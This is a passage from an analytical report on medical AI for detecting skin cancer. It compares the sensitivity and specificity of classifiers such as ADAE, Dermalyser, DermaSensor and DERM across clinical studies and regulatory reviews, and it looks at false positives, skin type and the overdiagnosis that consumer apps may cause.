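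| 75 and over | 243 / 451 | 92% | 57% | 0.88 | 70% |

This gap looks much more like overlap between melanoma and non-melanoma scores than the New York gap does. In the bell-curve model, non-melanomas score a third of a standard deviation higher in the oldest patients than in the 35-to-54 group, while melanomas score about the same. The dermatologists struggled with the same patients, which supports this reading because a fault in ADAE's scores would not affect them. If this reading is right, a higher threshold for the oldest patients would miss more cancers.

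Sensitivity ranged from 88 to 96 percent across the seven hospitals, so the threshold met its 85 percent target at all of them. Specificity was between 63 and 80 percent at six hospitals and 33 percent at the seventh, where ADAE cleared 9 of 27 non-melanomas. Its AUROC there was 0.78, compared with 0.92 at the others. Patients at that hospital were somewhat older and their lesions larger, and 11 percent of the lesions had no pigment, compared with 2 percent elsewhere. The dermatologists' specificity was also lowest there, at 59 percent, which suggests that difficult lesions are a more likely explanation than a camera problem. ADAE's specificity ranged only from 65 to 74 percent across the three camera set-ups in the test.

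ADAE was less sensitive to small melanomas than to melanomas overall. It caught about 55 of the 76 that were up to 6 millimetres wide, or 72 percent, well below the target. Dermatologists recognised fewer than half of these small melanomas. They made up 12 percent of all the melanomas but about 40 percent of those ADAE missed. A threshold can meet an overall sensitivity target while missing many small melanomas if it catches nearly all the large ones. The same threshold would give a lower sensitivity in a clinic that mostly sees small, early melanomas.

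Some of the New York patterns did not recur in Germany. ADAE's specificity on the head and neck was 67 percent, the same as its overall figure. Specificity was again lower for skin type I than for type III, but the gap was 11 percentage points instead of 28. In New York, ADAE flagged all 11 lesions without pigment, including the only melanoma among them. In Germany, it caught 38 percent of the very few unpigmented melanomas, while dermatologists caught 88 percent.

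### Swedish primary care

High sensitivity seemed to reduce specificity much less in a Swedish trial of Dermalyser, a smartphone app that scores dermatoscope images. In *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based decision support* (Papachristou, Söderholm and colleagues, 2024), doctors at 36 primary care centres photographed 253 lesions from 228 patients. Twenty-one were melanomas, ten of them in situ. The AUROC was 0.960, and the abstract reports a "maximum" sensitivity of 95.2 percent and specificity of 84.5 percent.

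Those maximum figures describe the best point on the ROC curve, which nobody could have known beforehand. The app's actual threshold was set using earlier images, on which it had 95 percent sensitivity and 78 percent specificity. OncLive's *AI Support Tool Demonstrates Detection Utility for Melanoma at Primary Care Practices* reports that, at this threshold, the app flagged 112 of the study's lesions, including 20 of the 21 melanomas, and cleared 140 of the 232 others. Specificity was therefore 60 percent, and the app produced 4.6 false positives for each melanoma it found, compared with 1.8 at the best point.

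Both thresholds caught 20 of the 21 melanomas, so the preset one was lower than it needed to be for these patients. But with so few melanomas, a somewhat higher threshold could easily have missed one or two more in another sample. The 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity is 77 to 99 percent.

The app's 60 percent specificity in Sweden was still well above ADAE's 37 percent in New York, but case mix could explain the whole difference. Swedish family doctors chose the lesions, whereas skin-cancer specialists in New York had already decided to biopsy theirs. According to EBSCO's *Artificial Intelligence for Skin Cancer Identification*, dermatologists judged 119 of the Swedish lesions benign without a biopsy. The other 113 non-melanomas went to a pathologist. If the app had cleared only 37 percent of those 113, as ADAE did in New York, it would have had to clear 82 percent of the 119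 easier lesions to reach its total of 140. That is plausible, given how much worse ADAE did on the contest images that had a pathologist's diagnosis.

Other differences favoured the app. Its patients were about five years younger on average than those in New York. Its trial also left out lesions that doctors took for basal or squamous cell carcinoma, as Munz (2024) notes in *AI-Based Smartphone App Proves Reliable in Diagnosis of Melanoma*, and ADAE had flagged every carcinoma of these two types. Separate results for the biopsied Swedish lesions would show whether the app is better than ADAE or was only tested on easier lesions.

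EBSCO's reviewer argues that the app is more cautious than family doctors but not clearly more accurate. The app was more cautious, flagging 112 lesions while the doctors marked 51 as highly suspicious. But at its best threshold it caught 20 of the 21 melanomas at a specificity of 84.5 percent, while the doctors' marks caught 12 at 83 percent. Caution alone can't explain why the app caught more melanomas without a lower specificity. Choosing the threshold with hindsight inflates the app's result, but probably doesn't account for all eight additional melanomas.

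The reviewer also counts 72 additional biopsies for the eight melanomas that the app flagged and the doctors had not marked as highly suspicious. However, the doctors had already decided to remove or refer all 253 lesions, so following the app would have reduced their referrals and excisions. No doctor followed it, because they used the app only after deciding what to do, according to the University of Gothenburg's *AI-based app can help physicians find skin melanoma*. The same statement names the trial's lead author as a co-founder of the company that developed the app.

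### Sensitivity transferred better than specificity

The next table compares each threshold's results with those on the images used to set it. The table includes the two smaller sets of biopsies from the New York hospital. The 71 percent for ADAE is its specificity on the contest images at 95 percent sensitivity.

| Classifier and lesions | Intended sensitivity | Observed sensitivity | Earlier specificity | Observed specificity |
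|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAE, New York study | 95% | 97% | 71% | 37% |
| ADAE, 147 earlier biopsies | 95% | 93% | 71% | 25% |
| ADAE, 408 biopsies outside the study | 95% | 100% | 71% | 35% |
| ADAE, seven German hospitals | at least 85% | 92% | – | 67% |
| Dermalyser, Swedish primary care | 95% | 95% | 78% | 60% |

Sensitivity was at most a few points below its target in every row. Specificity fell by 18 points in Sweden and by 34 to 46 in New York. A general rise in scores would have noticeably raised sensitivity too, so it is more likely that the benign lesions were harder to classify.

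A clinic that sees only suspicious lesions is therefore likely to get a lower specificity than the developer reports. ADAE's specificity on the 408 biopsies outside the study was close to the main result, so selective enrolment probably did not distort that result much.

### Pooled results from eleven studies

*Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven prospective studies with more than 2,500 participants. Nine of the studies gave results for dermatologists and five for AI alone.

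| | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80.9% (63.6 to 94.5) | 75.6% (64.5 to 85.6) |
| Dermatologists | 78.6% (67.5 to 88.1) | 75.3% (63.3 to 84.3) |

These averages provide little information about performance at a 95 percent sensitivity target because they mix very different thresholds, though they suggest that AI and dermatologists perform about equally well. The AI results range from 16 to 100 percent sensitivity and from 37 percent (ADAE in New York) to 98 percent specificity. Some systems flagged every lesion that scored at least 0.5, and others reported the most likely of seven diagnoses. The averages also weight the ten AI results equally, although one includes 140 melanomas and another only 18. Four of the ten come from a single product, DERM.

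Under the bell-curve model, a classifier with 80.9 percent sensitivity and 75.6 percent specificity would have a specificity of roughly 47 percent if its threshold were set for 95 percent sensitivity. The true figure for a typical system may be somewhat higher, because averaging points along a ROC curve gives a point below the curve.

Three of the studies compared AI with dermatologists on the same patients, and in all of them the AI systems had higher specificity but similar or lower sensitivity. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues think this may reflect the doctors' caution. In a Canadian study by MacLellan and colleagues, dermatologists had 96.6 percent sensitivity and 29.3 percent specificity, very close to ADAE's operating point in New York. One AI system in that study had 88.1 percent sensitivity and 78.8 percent specificity. With its threshold lowered to match the dermatologists' sensitivity,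 its specificity would have been about 56 percent in the model. That would still be nearly double the dermatologists' specificity, but the study made them look worse by counting their decision to excise as a diagnosis of melanoma, even though doctors often excise lesions they merely want to check.

Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues found a high risk of bias in how most studies chose their lesions. Nine of the eleven studies included only suspicious, pigmented or mole-like lesions. Nine did not report whether the pathologists knew the dermatologist's diagnosis, which could have influenced their own. The pooled AI figures omit the German results for ADAE because Heinlein's team ran the software after collecting the images.

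Diao, Zhu and Tang (2026), in *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, pooled ten largely overlapping studies. They found that AI had lower sensitivity than dermatologists and slightly higher specificity, with no clear clinical advantage. The two reviews give different sensitivities for the one study in which dermatologists made diagnoses with AI support. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues report 91.9 percent, and Diao and colleagues report 100 percent.

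### A newer model against dermatologists

All the AI systems in the Laiouar-Pedari review are convolutional networks, the type that dominated image recognition in the 2010s, and ADAE dates from 2020. These studies are mostly out of date as evidence of what AI can do with a skin image, but they remain the best evidence on preset thresholds because nobody has yet published a comparable clinical test of a newer model.

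One such model is PanDerm, a foundation model trained on more than two million skin images from 11 institutions, according to Pham and colleagues. Anriot and colleagues compared it with doctors on 1,117 prepared cases, including many rare and difficult ones, The ASCO Post reports, so the comparison shows how well the model reads images but not how a threshold performs on new patients.

In choosing among nine diagnoses, PanDerm was right in 72.2 percent of cases using the dermatoscope image alone. An older convolutional network scored 56.7 percent. The 652 doctors averaged 65.9 percent, and those with more than ten years' experience scored 74.2 percent. Adding ordinary photographs and patient information lowered PanDerm's score to 66.3 percent. The researchers recommend AI support mainly for less experienced clinicians (HMP Global, 2026).

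PanDerm's specificity for malignant lesions was 94 percent, but its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.82, which implies a sensitivity of only about 70 percent. In the bell-curve model, moving the threshold to catch 95 percent of the cancers would lower specificity to between 60 and 67 percent. The doctors' combined judgement had an AUROC of 0.78, which corresponds to a specificity of 29 percent at the same sensitivity. PanDerm therefore seems to have an advantage at high sensitivity, but it would still flag at least a third of the harmless lesions in this collection.

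### Lesions and patients outside these studies

In all three clinical studies, the software scored only lesions that a doctor had already found suspicious, so melanomas that the doctor dismissed were not counted. A second opinion would help most with these melanomas, but a classifier's sensitivity to them is unknown. It is probably lower than 95 percent, because a melanoma that looks harmless to a doctor may well look harmless to a classifier trained on images that doctors chose to take. Consistent with this, both ADAE and the dermatologists often missed the small melanomas in the German data.

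Specificity should be higher among lesions that have not raised concern, but there are far more of them. The Swedish researchers warn against using their app on all of a patient's lesions because, as Munz quotes them, this could produce "an unmanageable number of false-positive results".

The studies also provide almost no information about dark skin. In New York, 96 percent of the patients were White. Of the 2,427 lesions that the three studies scored at preset thresholds, only five, all in Germany, came from patients recorded as having skin type V or VI. ADAE flagged the one melanoma among them and three of the other four lesions. It also flagged all 12 melanomas in patients with type IV skin in New York and Germany combined, which is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 76 to 100 percent.

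In the German results for palms and soles, ADAE detected 10 of the 11 melanomas but cleared only 7 of the 18 other lesions, while the dermatologists cleared 14. This is a particular concern for people with dark skin, whose lesions often appear there.

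## Devices and apps on the market

Commercial products use thresholds like ADAE's, often with even lower specificity. Family doctors use DermaSensor to decide whether to refer a patient, British hospitals use DERM to sort patients whom family doctors have already referred, and anyone with a phone can download an app. A false positive has different consequences in each case.

Two earlier devices also had low specificity. MelaFind, which photographed lesions under several colours of light, caught about 98 percent of melanomas in its 2011 trial, with a specificity of about 10 percent. It received US approval that year but sold poorly, and its maker discontinued it in 2017. Nevisense, which measures how skin conducts a weak electric current, had a higher specificity of 34 percent in its 2014 trial, with 97 percent sensitivity. It received US approval in 2017.

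### DermaSensor in primary care

DermaSensor shines white light into a lesion and measures how the tissue scatters it, instead of taking a photograph. A classifier compares the result with the patterns of known cancers. The screen shows either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further", and a positive result comes with a score from 1 to 10. In January 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it for doctors who are not dermatologists, to help them decide whether to refer patients aged 40 or over with a suspicious lesion.

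Innolitics' *DermaSensor*, a page from a medical-software consultancy, reproduces the FDA's summary of its decision on the device. In the main study, 30 primary care physicians in the United States and Australia scanned 1,579 lesions that they found suspicious, then biopsied every one without seeing the device's results. The device flagged 95.5 percent of the target lesions and cleared 20.7 percent of the others. It produced 1,074 false positives, about five for each target lesion it found.

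The 95.5 percent covers four kinds of lesion, and melanoma is the one the device detected least well.

| Target lesion | Number | Flagged | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 29 | 24 | 5 | 82.8% |
| Severely atypical moles | 19 | 18 | 1 | 94.7% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 86 | 84 | 2 | 97.7% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 90 | 88 | 2 | 97.8% |
| All | 224 | 214 | 10 | 95.5% |

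Melanomas were 13 percent of the target lesions but half of the misses. Counting severely atypical moles with the melanomas, as the FDA does in most of its melanoma figures, raises sensitivity to 87.5 percent. The sample is small, and the 95 percent confidence interval for melanoma alone runs from 64 to 94 percent. But a device that truly caught 95 percent of melanomas would miss five or more out of 29 only about 1 percent of the time.

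The physicians' own judgement had a sensitivity of 83.0 percent and a specificity of 54.2 percent on the same lesions. The device found 28 more target lesions than the physicians and produced about 450 more false positives, or 16 for each extra target lesion. The FDA summary lists how many lesions received each device score, so readers can calculate the results at higher thresholds and see how much of this difference comes from the threshold.

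| What counts as positive | Sensitivity | Specificity | False positives per target lesion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any "Investigate Further" result | 95.5% | 20.7% | 5.0 |
| Score of 2 or more | 89.7% | 34.7% | 4.4 |
| Score of 3 or more | 86.6% | 49.9% | 3.5 |
| Score of 4 or more | 79.9% | 61.8% | 2.9 |
| Physicians' judgement | 83.0% | 54.2% | 3.3 |

If the device were set to the physicians' sensitivity of 83 percent, its specificity would be about 56 percent, barely better than theirs. Most of its extra sensitivity therefore comes from a lower threshold for flagging lesions. Its advantage is clearer at high sensitivity. The FDA estimates that physicians who caught 95.5 percent of the target lesions would clear only 9 percent of the benign ones, less than half the share that the device clears.

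The device's results also vary from scan to scan. In a separate test on 64 lesions, a second scan repeated a "Monitor" result only 46 percent of the time. A doctor who scanned every lesion twice and referred after any positive result would clear about one benign lesion in ten.

DermaSensor's threshold transferred well. On the biopsied lesions the company used to tune the device, sensitivity was 96.5 percent and specificity was 20.6 percent, almost the same as in the main study. ADAE's specificity fell much further between its contest images and the clinics, where the benign lesions were harder to classify. DermaSensor's tuning and test figures both came from lesions that doctors had chosen to biopsy. Its specificity was 33 percent on tuning lesions that doctors had selected but not biopsied.

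### Melanoma in dermatology clinics

Hartman, Trepanowski and colleagues (2024) report better results for melanoma in *Multicenter prospective blinded melanoma detection study with a handheld elastic scattering spectroscopy*. Dermatologists at ten sites used DermaSensor on 440 suspected melanomas, which they then biopsied. The device flagged 42 of the 44 melanomas (95.5 percent) and cleared 106 of the 326 benign lesions (32.5 percent). DermaSensor's manufacturer funded the study and wrote its protocol.

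This 95.5 percent is the sensitivity for melanoma alone, although the primary-care study happens to have the same figure for all target lesions. The melanoma sensitivities in the two studies, 83 and 95.5 percent, are far apart, but the studies included so few melanomas that chance could explain the gap. The pooled sensitivity is 90 percent (66 of 73 melanomas), with a confidence interval of roughly 82 to 95 percent.

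The 12-point higher specificity in the specialists' clinics is harder to explain, because one would expect more difficult lesions there. Moles made up 63 percent of the benign lesions in those clinics and 37 percent in primary care, and the device clears moles more often than other growths. Judging by the primary-care results, however, that difference would account for only two or three of the 12 points. Specificity also varied with size, from 39 percent for lesions under 6 millimetres to 20 percent for larger ones. ADAE showed the same pattern in New York.

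If the dermatologists had skipped the biopsy after every "Monitor" result, they would have avoided 106 biopsies of benign lesions and missed two melanomas, one in situ and one 0.3 millimetres thick. But the device ranked lesions only about as well as the dermatologists did, with an AUROC for melanoma of 0.758 compared with their 0.747.

### What the device does to referrals

A low specificity matters less if doctors overrule false positives. The FDA summary describes three studies in which primary care physicians decided from pictures of lesions whether to refer the patient, with and without the device's result. The last column of the table uses the bell-curve model to estimate what their specificity would have been without the device if they had referred enough additional patients to match the higher sensitivity they reached with it.

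| Reader study | Sensitivity, alone | Sensitivity, with device | Specificity, alone | Specificity, with device | Specificity, referring more without device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All skin cancers, 108 physicians | 82.0% | 91.4% | 44.2% | 32.4% | 28% |
| Mostly pigmented lesions, 77 physicians | 80.5% | 86.3% | 45.7% | 35.1% | 37% |
| Suspected melanoma, 118 physicians | 73.7% | 81.8% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 34% |

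The physicians ignored many of the device's false positives, so their specificity when using it stayed well above the device's own 20.7 percent, though it still fell by 6 to 12 percentage points. In two of the studies, the device helped somewhat more than telling physicians to refer more patients would have. In the study of mostly pigmented lesions, the two would have had about the same effect.

If 14 percent of 1,000 lesions were cancers or severely atypical moles, as in the main study, the changes would produce 48 to 101 extra needless referrals and 8 to 13 extra correct ones. That is 4 to 11 extra needless referrals for each extra correct one. This ratio would be higher in a practice where fewer suspicious lesions are cancer.

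The FDA gives a more favourable ratio for the pigmented-lesion study. After seeing a correct positive result, physicians changed 248 wrong decisions about melanomas to "refer". After a false negative, they changed 49 correct decisions to "do not refer". The FDA concludes that the device was five times as likely to correct a decision as to harm one. This ratio covers only melanomas, so it leaves out every needless referral. The physicians were also judging pictures, without having to reassure a patient or consider a waiting list. The FDA acknowledges that doctors may rely on the device differently in practice.

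### Results by skin type and age

The next table shows the primary-care results by Fitzpatrick skin type, from a fuller copy of the FDA summary at Innolitics. The target condition here is melanoma or a severely atypical mole, and specificity is calculated only from the 913 benign lesions that the FDA used for the melanoma analysis.

| Skin type | Target lesions flagged | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
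| I | 10 of 10 | 19% |
| II | 11 of 12 | 24% |
| III | 11 of 14 | 21% |
| IV | 4 of 5 | 26% |
| V | 5 of 6 | 26% |
| VI | 1 of 1 | 33% |

Specificity was no lower in the darker skin types, although type VI included only 15 benign lesions. For types IV to VI together, the device flagged 10 of 12 target lesions, compared with 8 of 12 for the physicians. According to the FDA, this suggests a "margin of safety", but the evidence is weak because the confidence interval for 10 of 12 runs from about 55 to 95 percent. In the reader study, physicians' sensitivity for type IV skin fell from 73 to 58 percent with the device, but those figures are based on only two melanomas.

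These results also provide little evidence about skin colour. Of the 1,005 participants, 976 were White and seven were Black, although 276 were classed as having Fitzpatrick type IV, V or VI skin. Only 29 participants were not White, so at least 99 of the 128 people with type V or VI skin were White. Fitzpatrick type was therefore a poor proxy for skin colour in this study. The study also excluded lesions on the palms and soles, where melanomas in dark-skinned people often appear.

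Age made a larger difference. Specificity for all target lesions was 22 to 24 percent for patients aged 40 to 69, but 13 percent for those in their seventies and 11 percent for those in their eighties. Sensitivity was 97 to 98 percent in the two oldest groups. ADAE also flagged more benign lesions in older patients, which suggests that the lower specificity at older ages isn't specific to photographs.

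### Why the FDA accepted 20.7 percent

The FDA called the specificity "clinically acceptable" because a missed cancer, particularly a melanoma, does much more harm than a false positive. It also reasoned that the device's result is only one part of the doctor's decision, and that a dermatologist makes the final decision. But the danger of missing melanoma is an incomplete justification for the false positives, because melanoma is the cancer that the device misses most often.

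The study's formal test of specificity was very easy to pass. Sensitivity and specificity had to add up to more than 100 percent, and a device that flagged lesions at random would score 100 percent on average. With a sensitivity of 95.5 percent, any specificity clearly above 4.5 percent would have been enough. The test for sensitivity was much stricter. The device had to be more sensitive than the physicians, and a secondary test required its sensitivity to exceed 90 percent, roughly the figure for dermatologists in published research.

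The FDA's rules for later devices of this kind have the same imbalance between sensitivity and specificity. A manufacturer must show at least 90 percent sensitivity for lesions with a high potential to spread, or give a clinical reason for a lower figure. The rules set no minimum specificity and require only that the manufacturer justify the figure its device achieves.

DermaSensor reached that 90 percent partly because of its age limit. Across all ages, the device flagged 87.5 percent of melanomas and severely atypical moles. It flagged five of seven in patients under 40, and leaving those patients out raises the figure to 90.2 percent, or 37 of 41. One more miss among those 41 would have put it below 90 percent. Seven lesions are too few to show that the device works less well in younger people, but the two misses are a good reason not to assume that it works for them.

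The FDA also requires that doctors use the device only on lesions that already look suspicious, not for screening, and never as the sole basis for a diagnosis. The labelling must state that there are few data on melanoma in skin types IV to VI, and that doctors should rely mainly on their own concern when deciding whether to refer patients with these skin types. The company must also run another study after the launch, with extra patients from these groups.

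### DERM in the National Health Service

DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, is meant to identify patients who can safely leave the urgent hospital service to which British family doctors send anyone with a suspected skin cancer. A photographer or healthcare assistant takes dermatoscope pictures with a phone. If DERM classifies all of a patient's lesions as benign, the patient can go home without seeing a dermatologist. Otherwise a hospital dermatologist reviews the pictures.

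*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, which the company that makes DERM funded and partly wrote, reports that DERM's thresholds are set to target a sensitivity of at least 95 percent for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma. The target is 90 percent for basal cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease, an early squamous cell cancer confined to the outermost layer of the skin.

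DERM reports the most dangerous diagnosis whose threshold the lesion's score crosses, even if a harmless one is more likely. It labels a probable seborrheic keratosis "melanoma" if the melanoma score is high enough. A lesion counts as benign only if its scores stay below every threshold, so adding a disease to the list can lower specificity but never raise it.

The company replaced version A with version B in April 2022, aiming for higher specificity at the same targets. In the table, a lesion counts as referred if DERM gave it any label except benign.

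| | Birmingham, version A | Birmingham, version B | West Suffolk, version A | West Suffolk, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas labelled melanoma | 133 of 140 | 58 of 58 | 32 of 33 | 18 of 18 |
| Cancers, precancers and atypical moles referred | 93% | 87% | 95% | 90% |
| Benign lesions cleared (specificity) | 49% | 73% | 41% | 70% |

Specificity rose by 24 points in Birmingham and 29 in West Suffolk. In the bell-curve model, about half of the gain comes from better separation of benign lesions from the rest, and the other half from accepting more misses, because the share of target lesions referred fell by about six points in both places. Version B referred every confirmed cancer, so the 123 lesions it missed were precancers and atypical moles. Missing more of these is a sensible tradeoff for a service meant to find cancer.

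The two versions were tested on different lesions, however. Cancer made up 16 percent of the Birmingham lesions for version A and 7 percent for version B, so the benign lesions in the version B test may also have been easier to classify.

Version B caught all 76 known melanomas, which would support a true sensitivity above 95 percent if a pathologist had examined every lesion. But a dermatologist judged most of the benign lesions by eye, often after seeing DERM's result, so a melanoma that both missed would count as a correct all-clear. Reassuringly, no discharged patients had come back with a cancer in the same lesion by the time of the study, but the follow-up period was short.

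During the study, a dermatologist working with the company checked every patient DERM cleared. For version B, these dermatologists referred 734 of the 1,783 cleared patients (about 40 percent) to the hospital, which found no skin cancer among them. This result is the company's best argument for letting DERM work alone. It also shows that highly specific software saves fewer appointments if a cautious person has to approve every discharge.

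### The NICE recommendation

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on treatments and devices. *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (NICE, 2025) recommends DERM as an option for three years while its manufacturer gathers more evidence. Hospitals can let DERM discharge patients without a human check, as long as they monitor its accuracy and add professional review where necessary. A healthcare professional must review the case if the patient has black or brown skin. NICE updated its evidence plan and its discussion of darker skin in March 2026 but left the recommendations unchanged.

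DERM's sensitivity is fairly consistent across the data that NICE considered. In the company's NHS records up to November 2023, it was 97 percent for all skin cancers and 95 percent for melanoma. The records covered 85,955 lesions, but the calculation used only the 27,747 that had been assessed by a recent version of DERM and had final outcomes.

The specificity figures vary much more:

| Evidence considered by NICE | DERM's specificity | Comparison |
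|---|---|---|
| Study against remote dermatologists | 73% | 72% |
| Study against dermatologists seeing patients in person | 45% | 77% |
| Assumption in the company's economic model, from real-world data | 42% | – |

About 6 percent of urgent skin-cancer referrals are cancer, so about 940 of every 1,000 referred patients don't have it. At 73 percent specificity, about 250 of those 940 would still need a dermatologist's review, compared with about 545 at 42 percent. NICE therefore asks for more evidence on specificity as well as sensitivity. The FDA could tolerate low specificity in a device meant to find cancers, but DERM's purpose is to clear patients who don't have cancer.

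NICE's rule for darker skin protects patients against missed cancers, since hardly any of the evidence comes from people with black or brown skin. But it also means these patients must wait for a person to agree with DERM's result before they can leave the urgent service, while patients with lighter skin can leave on the result alone.

People with type V and VI skin may already be getting more false positives. In the Birmingham and West Suffolk data, DERM's specificity on their lesions was only 44 percent, although two-thirds of those lesions went through version B. If DERM had performed as well on them as on everyone else's lesions at the same hospital and with the same version, its specificity would have been about 65 percent. This 21-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It could reflect different kinds of benign lesion or higher scores on darker skin, but the published counts are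 not enough to tell which.

The company says DERM has not missed a cancer in patients with darker skin, and NICE's assessors read this as a sign that it is as accurate in darker skin as in lighter skin. But a classifier can catch every cancer in one group and still flag a much larger share of harmless lesions in that group than it does in others.

### Accuracy, appointments and cost

Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence for NICE in *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral*. Using company data, they estimated DERM's sensitivity for any skin cancer at 96.1 percent and its specificity at 65.4 percent. The confidence intervals are narrow, at about 1.5 percentage points, but don't reflect the large differences between studies. All the studies excluded a substantial proportion of patients, which could bias the results.

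Walton and colleagues also looked at Moleanalyzer Pro, a commercial system for melanoma. Its pooled sensitivity and specificity were both about 84 percent, so it runs at a much higher threshold than DERM. In the bell-curve model, raising its sensitivity to 95 percent would lower its specificity to about 65 percent. NICE left it out of the recommendation because its makers intend it to help with biopsy decisions, not to sort referrals.

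If DERM worked alone, about half of the patients it assessed could go home without seeing a dermatologist, according to trial data in the review. About 1 percent of patients would go home with an undiagnosed cancer, mostly basal cell carcinoma, which rarely spreads. Based on the pooled sensitivity and the national cancer rate of 6 percent, the expected figure is only about 0.2 percent. So the trial patients must have had a higher cancer rate than the national one, or DERM must have missed a larger share of cancers than the pooled sensitivity implies.

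The saving is smaller as a share of all urgent referrals. About a quarter of the lesions in the NHS records were ineligible for DERM, for example because hair covered them or they were on the palms or soles. If half of the remaining patients are discharged, that is about 38 percent of all urgent referrals. If second readers overturn 40 percent of those discharges, the share falls to about 22 percent. Patients and especially clinicians strongly resisted using DERM without any check by a dermatologist.

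Nobody has yet shown that DERM saves money. Walton and colleagues found no published study of its cost-effectiveness. The company's model suggested that DERM could be highly cost-effective, but Walton and colleagues thought that some of the model's assumptions were optimistic and that it might overstate the savings from specificity.

Whether DERM reduces work depends heavily on what it replaces. NICE cites estimates of 35 to 84 percent for the specificity of dermatologists who work from pictures. DERM would prevent many appointments if the true figure is near 35 percent, but could easily create more work than it saves if the figure is near 84 percent. Each assessment costs £30, plus £8.20 if NHS staff review the pictures and £17 if the company's dermatologist provides a second reading.

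### Ten apps for the public

Consumer apps have no doctor to choose the lesions or check the result. Researchers at Northwestern University tested ten such apps on photographs from nearly 200 patients and compared the results with doctors' assessments. According to ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026), no app met the researchers' standards for both finding suspicious lesions and ruling out benign ones.

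One app missed all 20 biopsy-confirmed melanomas. Even allowing for the small sample, its true sensitivity on such pictures is unlikely to be above 17 percent. Other apps flagged harmless spots. Angela Lamb, a dermatologist who was not involved in the study, described showing an app ten spots and having it label all of them as skin cancer.

The weakness of setting a target for sensitivity alone is that an app could meet it by flagging every spot, which would make its results useless. DermaSensor's main study at least ruled out this extreme case by testing whether sensitivity and specificity added up to more than 100 percent.

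An earlier analysis of 43 apps, cited in the study of DERM in Birmingham and West Suffolk, found that on average they caught only 28 percent of melanomas, at a specificity of 81 percent. The specificity was high because the apps rarely flagged anything. They flagged 19 percent of other lesions, so they did only slightly better than guessing. In the bell-curve model, lowering such an app's threshold enough to catch 95 percent of melanomas would reduce its specificity to about 9 percent.

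### What follows a false positive

The same specificity can be tolerable in one setting and harmful in another, depending on what would have happened without the software.

| | DermaSensor | DERM | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the lesion | A family doctor who finds it suspicious | A family doctor who has made an urgent referral | The user |
| Benign lesions flagged, out of 100 | About 79 | 27 to 58 | Varies widely between apps |
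| What a false positive leads to | Possibly a referral to a dermatologist | A dermatologist's look at the pictures | Worry, and perhaps a visit to a doctor |
| Without the software | The doctor would often have referred the patient anyway | A dermatologist would have assessed the patient anyway | Often nothing |

Most of DermaSensor's false positives don't change whether the patient is referred. In the reader studies, physicians without the device already referred 54 to 56 of every 100 benign lesions, and with it they referred 6 to 12 more. Each extra referral means a wait, an appointment and possibly a biopsy for a patient whose doctor would otherwise have sent them home.

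After a false positive from DERM, the patient usually stays in the queue for a dermatologist, which they could otherwise have left early. The label could also do some harm. NICE reports that some healthcare professionals worried that melanoma labels would lead to more biopsies. Of the 540 Birmingham lesions that version B labelled melanoma, only 58 were melanomas. A dermatologist who knows that about nine in ten of these labels are wrong can discount them, but it is harder to leave a spot alone once software has labelled it melanoma.

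False positives from apps are the most likely to lead to medical care that would not otherwise have happened. Many users photograph spots that no doctor has found suspicious, so melanoma will be much rarer than in any of the clinical studies, and nearly all flagged spots will be harmless. Users can't weigh the result against an examination and may not know how often the app is wrong. Some will worry but do nothing, and others will book an appointment, which then appears in health-care claims.

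## From false positives to biopsies and overdiagnosed melanoma

In 2019 a Dutch health insurer offered 2.2 million adults free use of SkinVision, an app that rates a phone photograph of a spot as low or high risk. Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues (2023), in *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection*, compared that year's insurance claims from 18,960 users with those from 56,880 non-users, matched on characteristics such as age, sex and skin-cancer history.

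Dermatologists submitted claims for a skin cancer or precancer for 6.0 percent of users and 4.6 percent of non-users. They submitted claims for moles and other benign growths for 5.9 percent of users and 1.7 percent of non-users. Per 1,000 people, that is about 14 more with a cancer or precancer and 42 more with a benign lesion among users than among non-users. Family doctors also did 75 biopsies and excisions per 1,000 users, compared with 34 per 1,000 non-users.

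### Did the app cause the extra claims?

The app's ratings explain only part of the difference. The next table splits users into those who received at least one high-risk rating, either from the app or from the remote dermatologists who checked its results, and those who never did. Each group has its own matched non-users.

| Share with a dermatologist's claim | Flagged users | Their non-users | Never-flagged users | Their non-users |
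|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 6.3% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Precancer | 3.0% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Mole or benign growth | 9.9% | 1.6% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| Unrelated skin problem | 6.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.9% |

Users who never had a high-risk rating were still twice as likely as non-users to have a claim for a benign lesion. They account for more than a quarter of the extra benign claims, and false positives can't have caused those. People who download a skin-cancer app are probably already more worried about their skin. If flagged users were as worried as unflagged users, the flags would account for a little over half of the extra benign claims.

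The same doubt applies to the extra cancers. Nearly all of them were in flagged users, which is consistent with the app sending people to a doctor with cancers they would otherwise have ignored. But someone with a growing lump has a reason both to open the app and to see a doctor, and the researchers could not match people on whether they had such a lump. Users and non-users had similar claims for unrelated problems, such as varicose veins, so users were not simply people who often see dermatologists, but this comparison can't show whether they were already worried about a particular spot.

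The claims also don't record the type or stage of each cancer, so nobody knows how many were melanomas. At least four in five flagged users had no claim from a dermatologist for any skin growth. Some may have seen only a family doctor, and the data don't include ordinary visits to family doctors.

Smak Gregoor and colleagues put the cost of each additional cancer or precancer diagnosed at €2,567, of which €1,843 was spent on the app and on benign lesions. They estimate that an app with perfect accuracy would reduce the total to €1,119. These figures all assume that the app caused the extra diagnoses. A randomised trial that could test this assumption was under way when they published.

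### Biopsies, scars and waiting times

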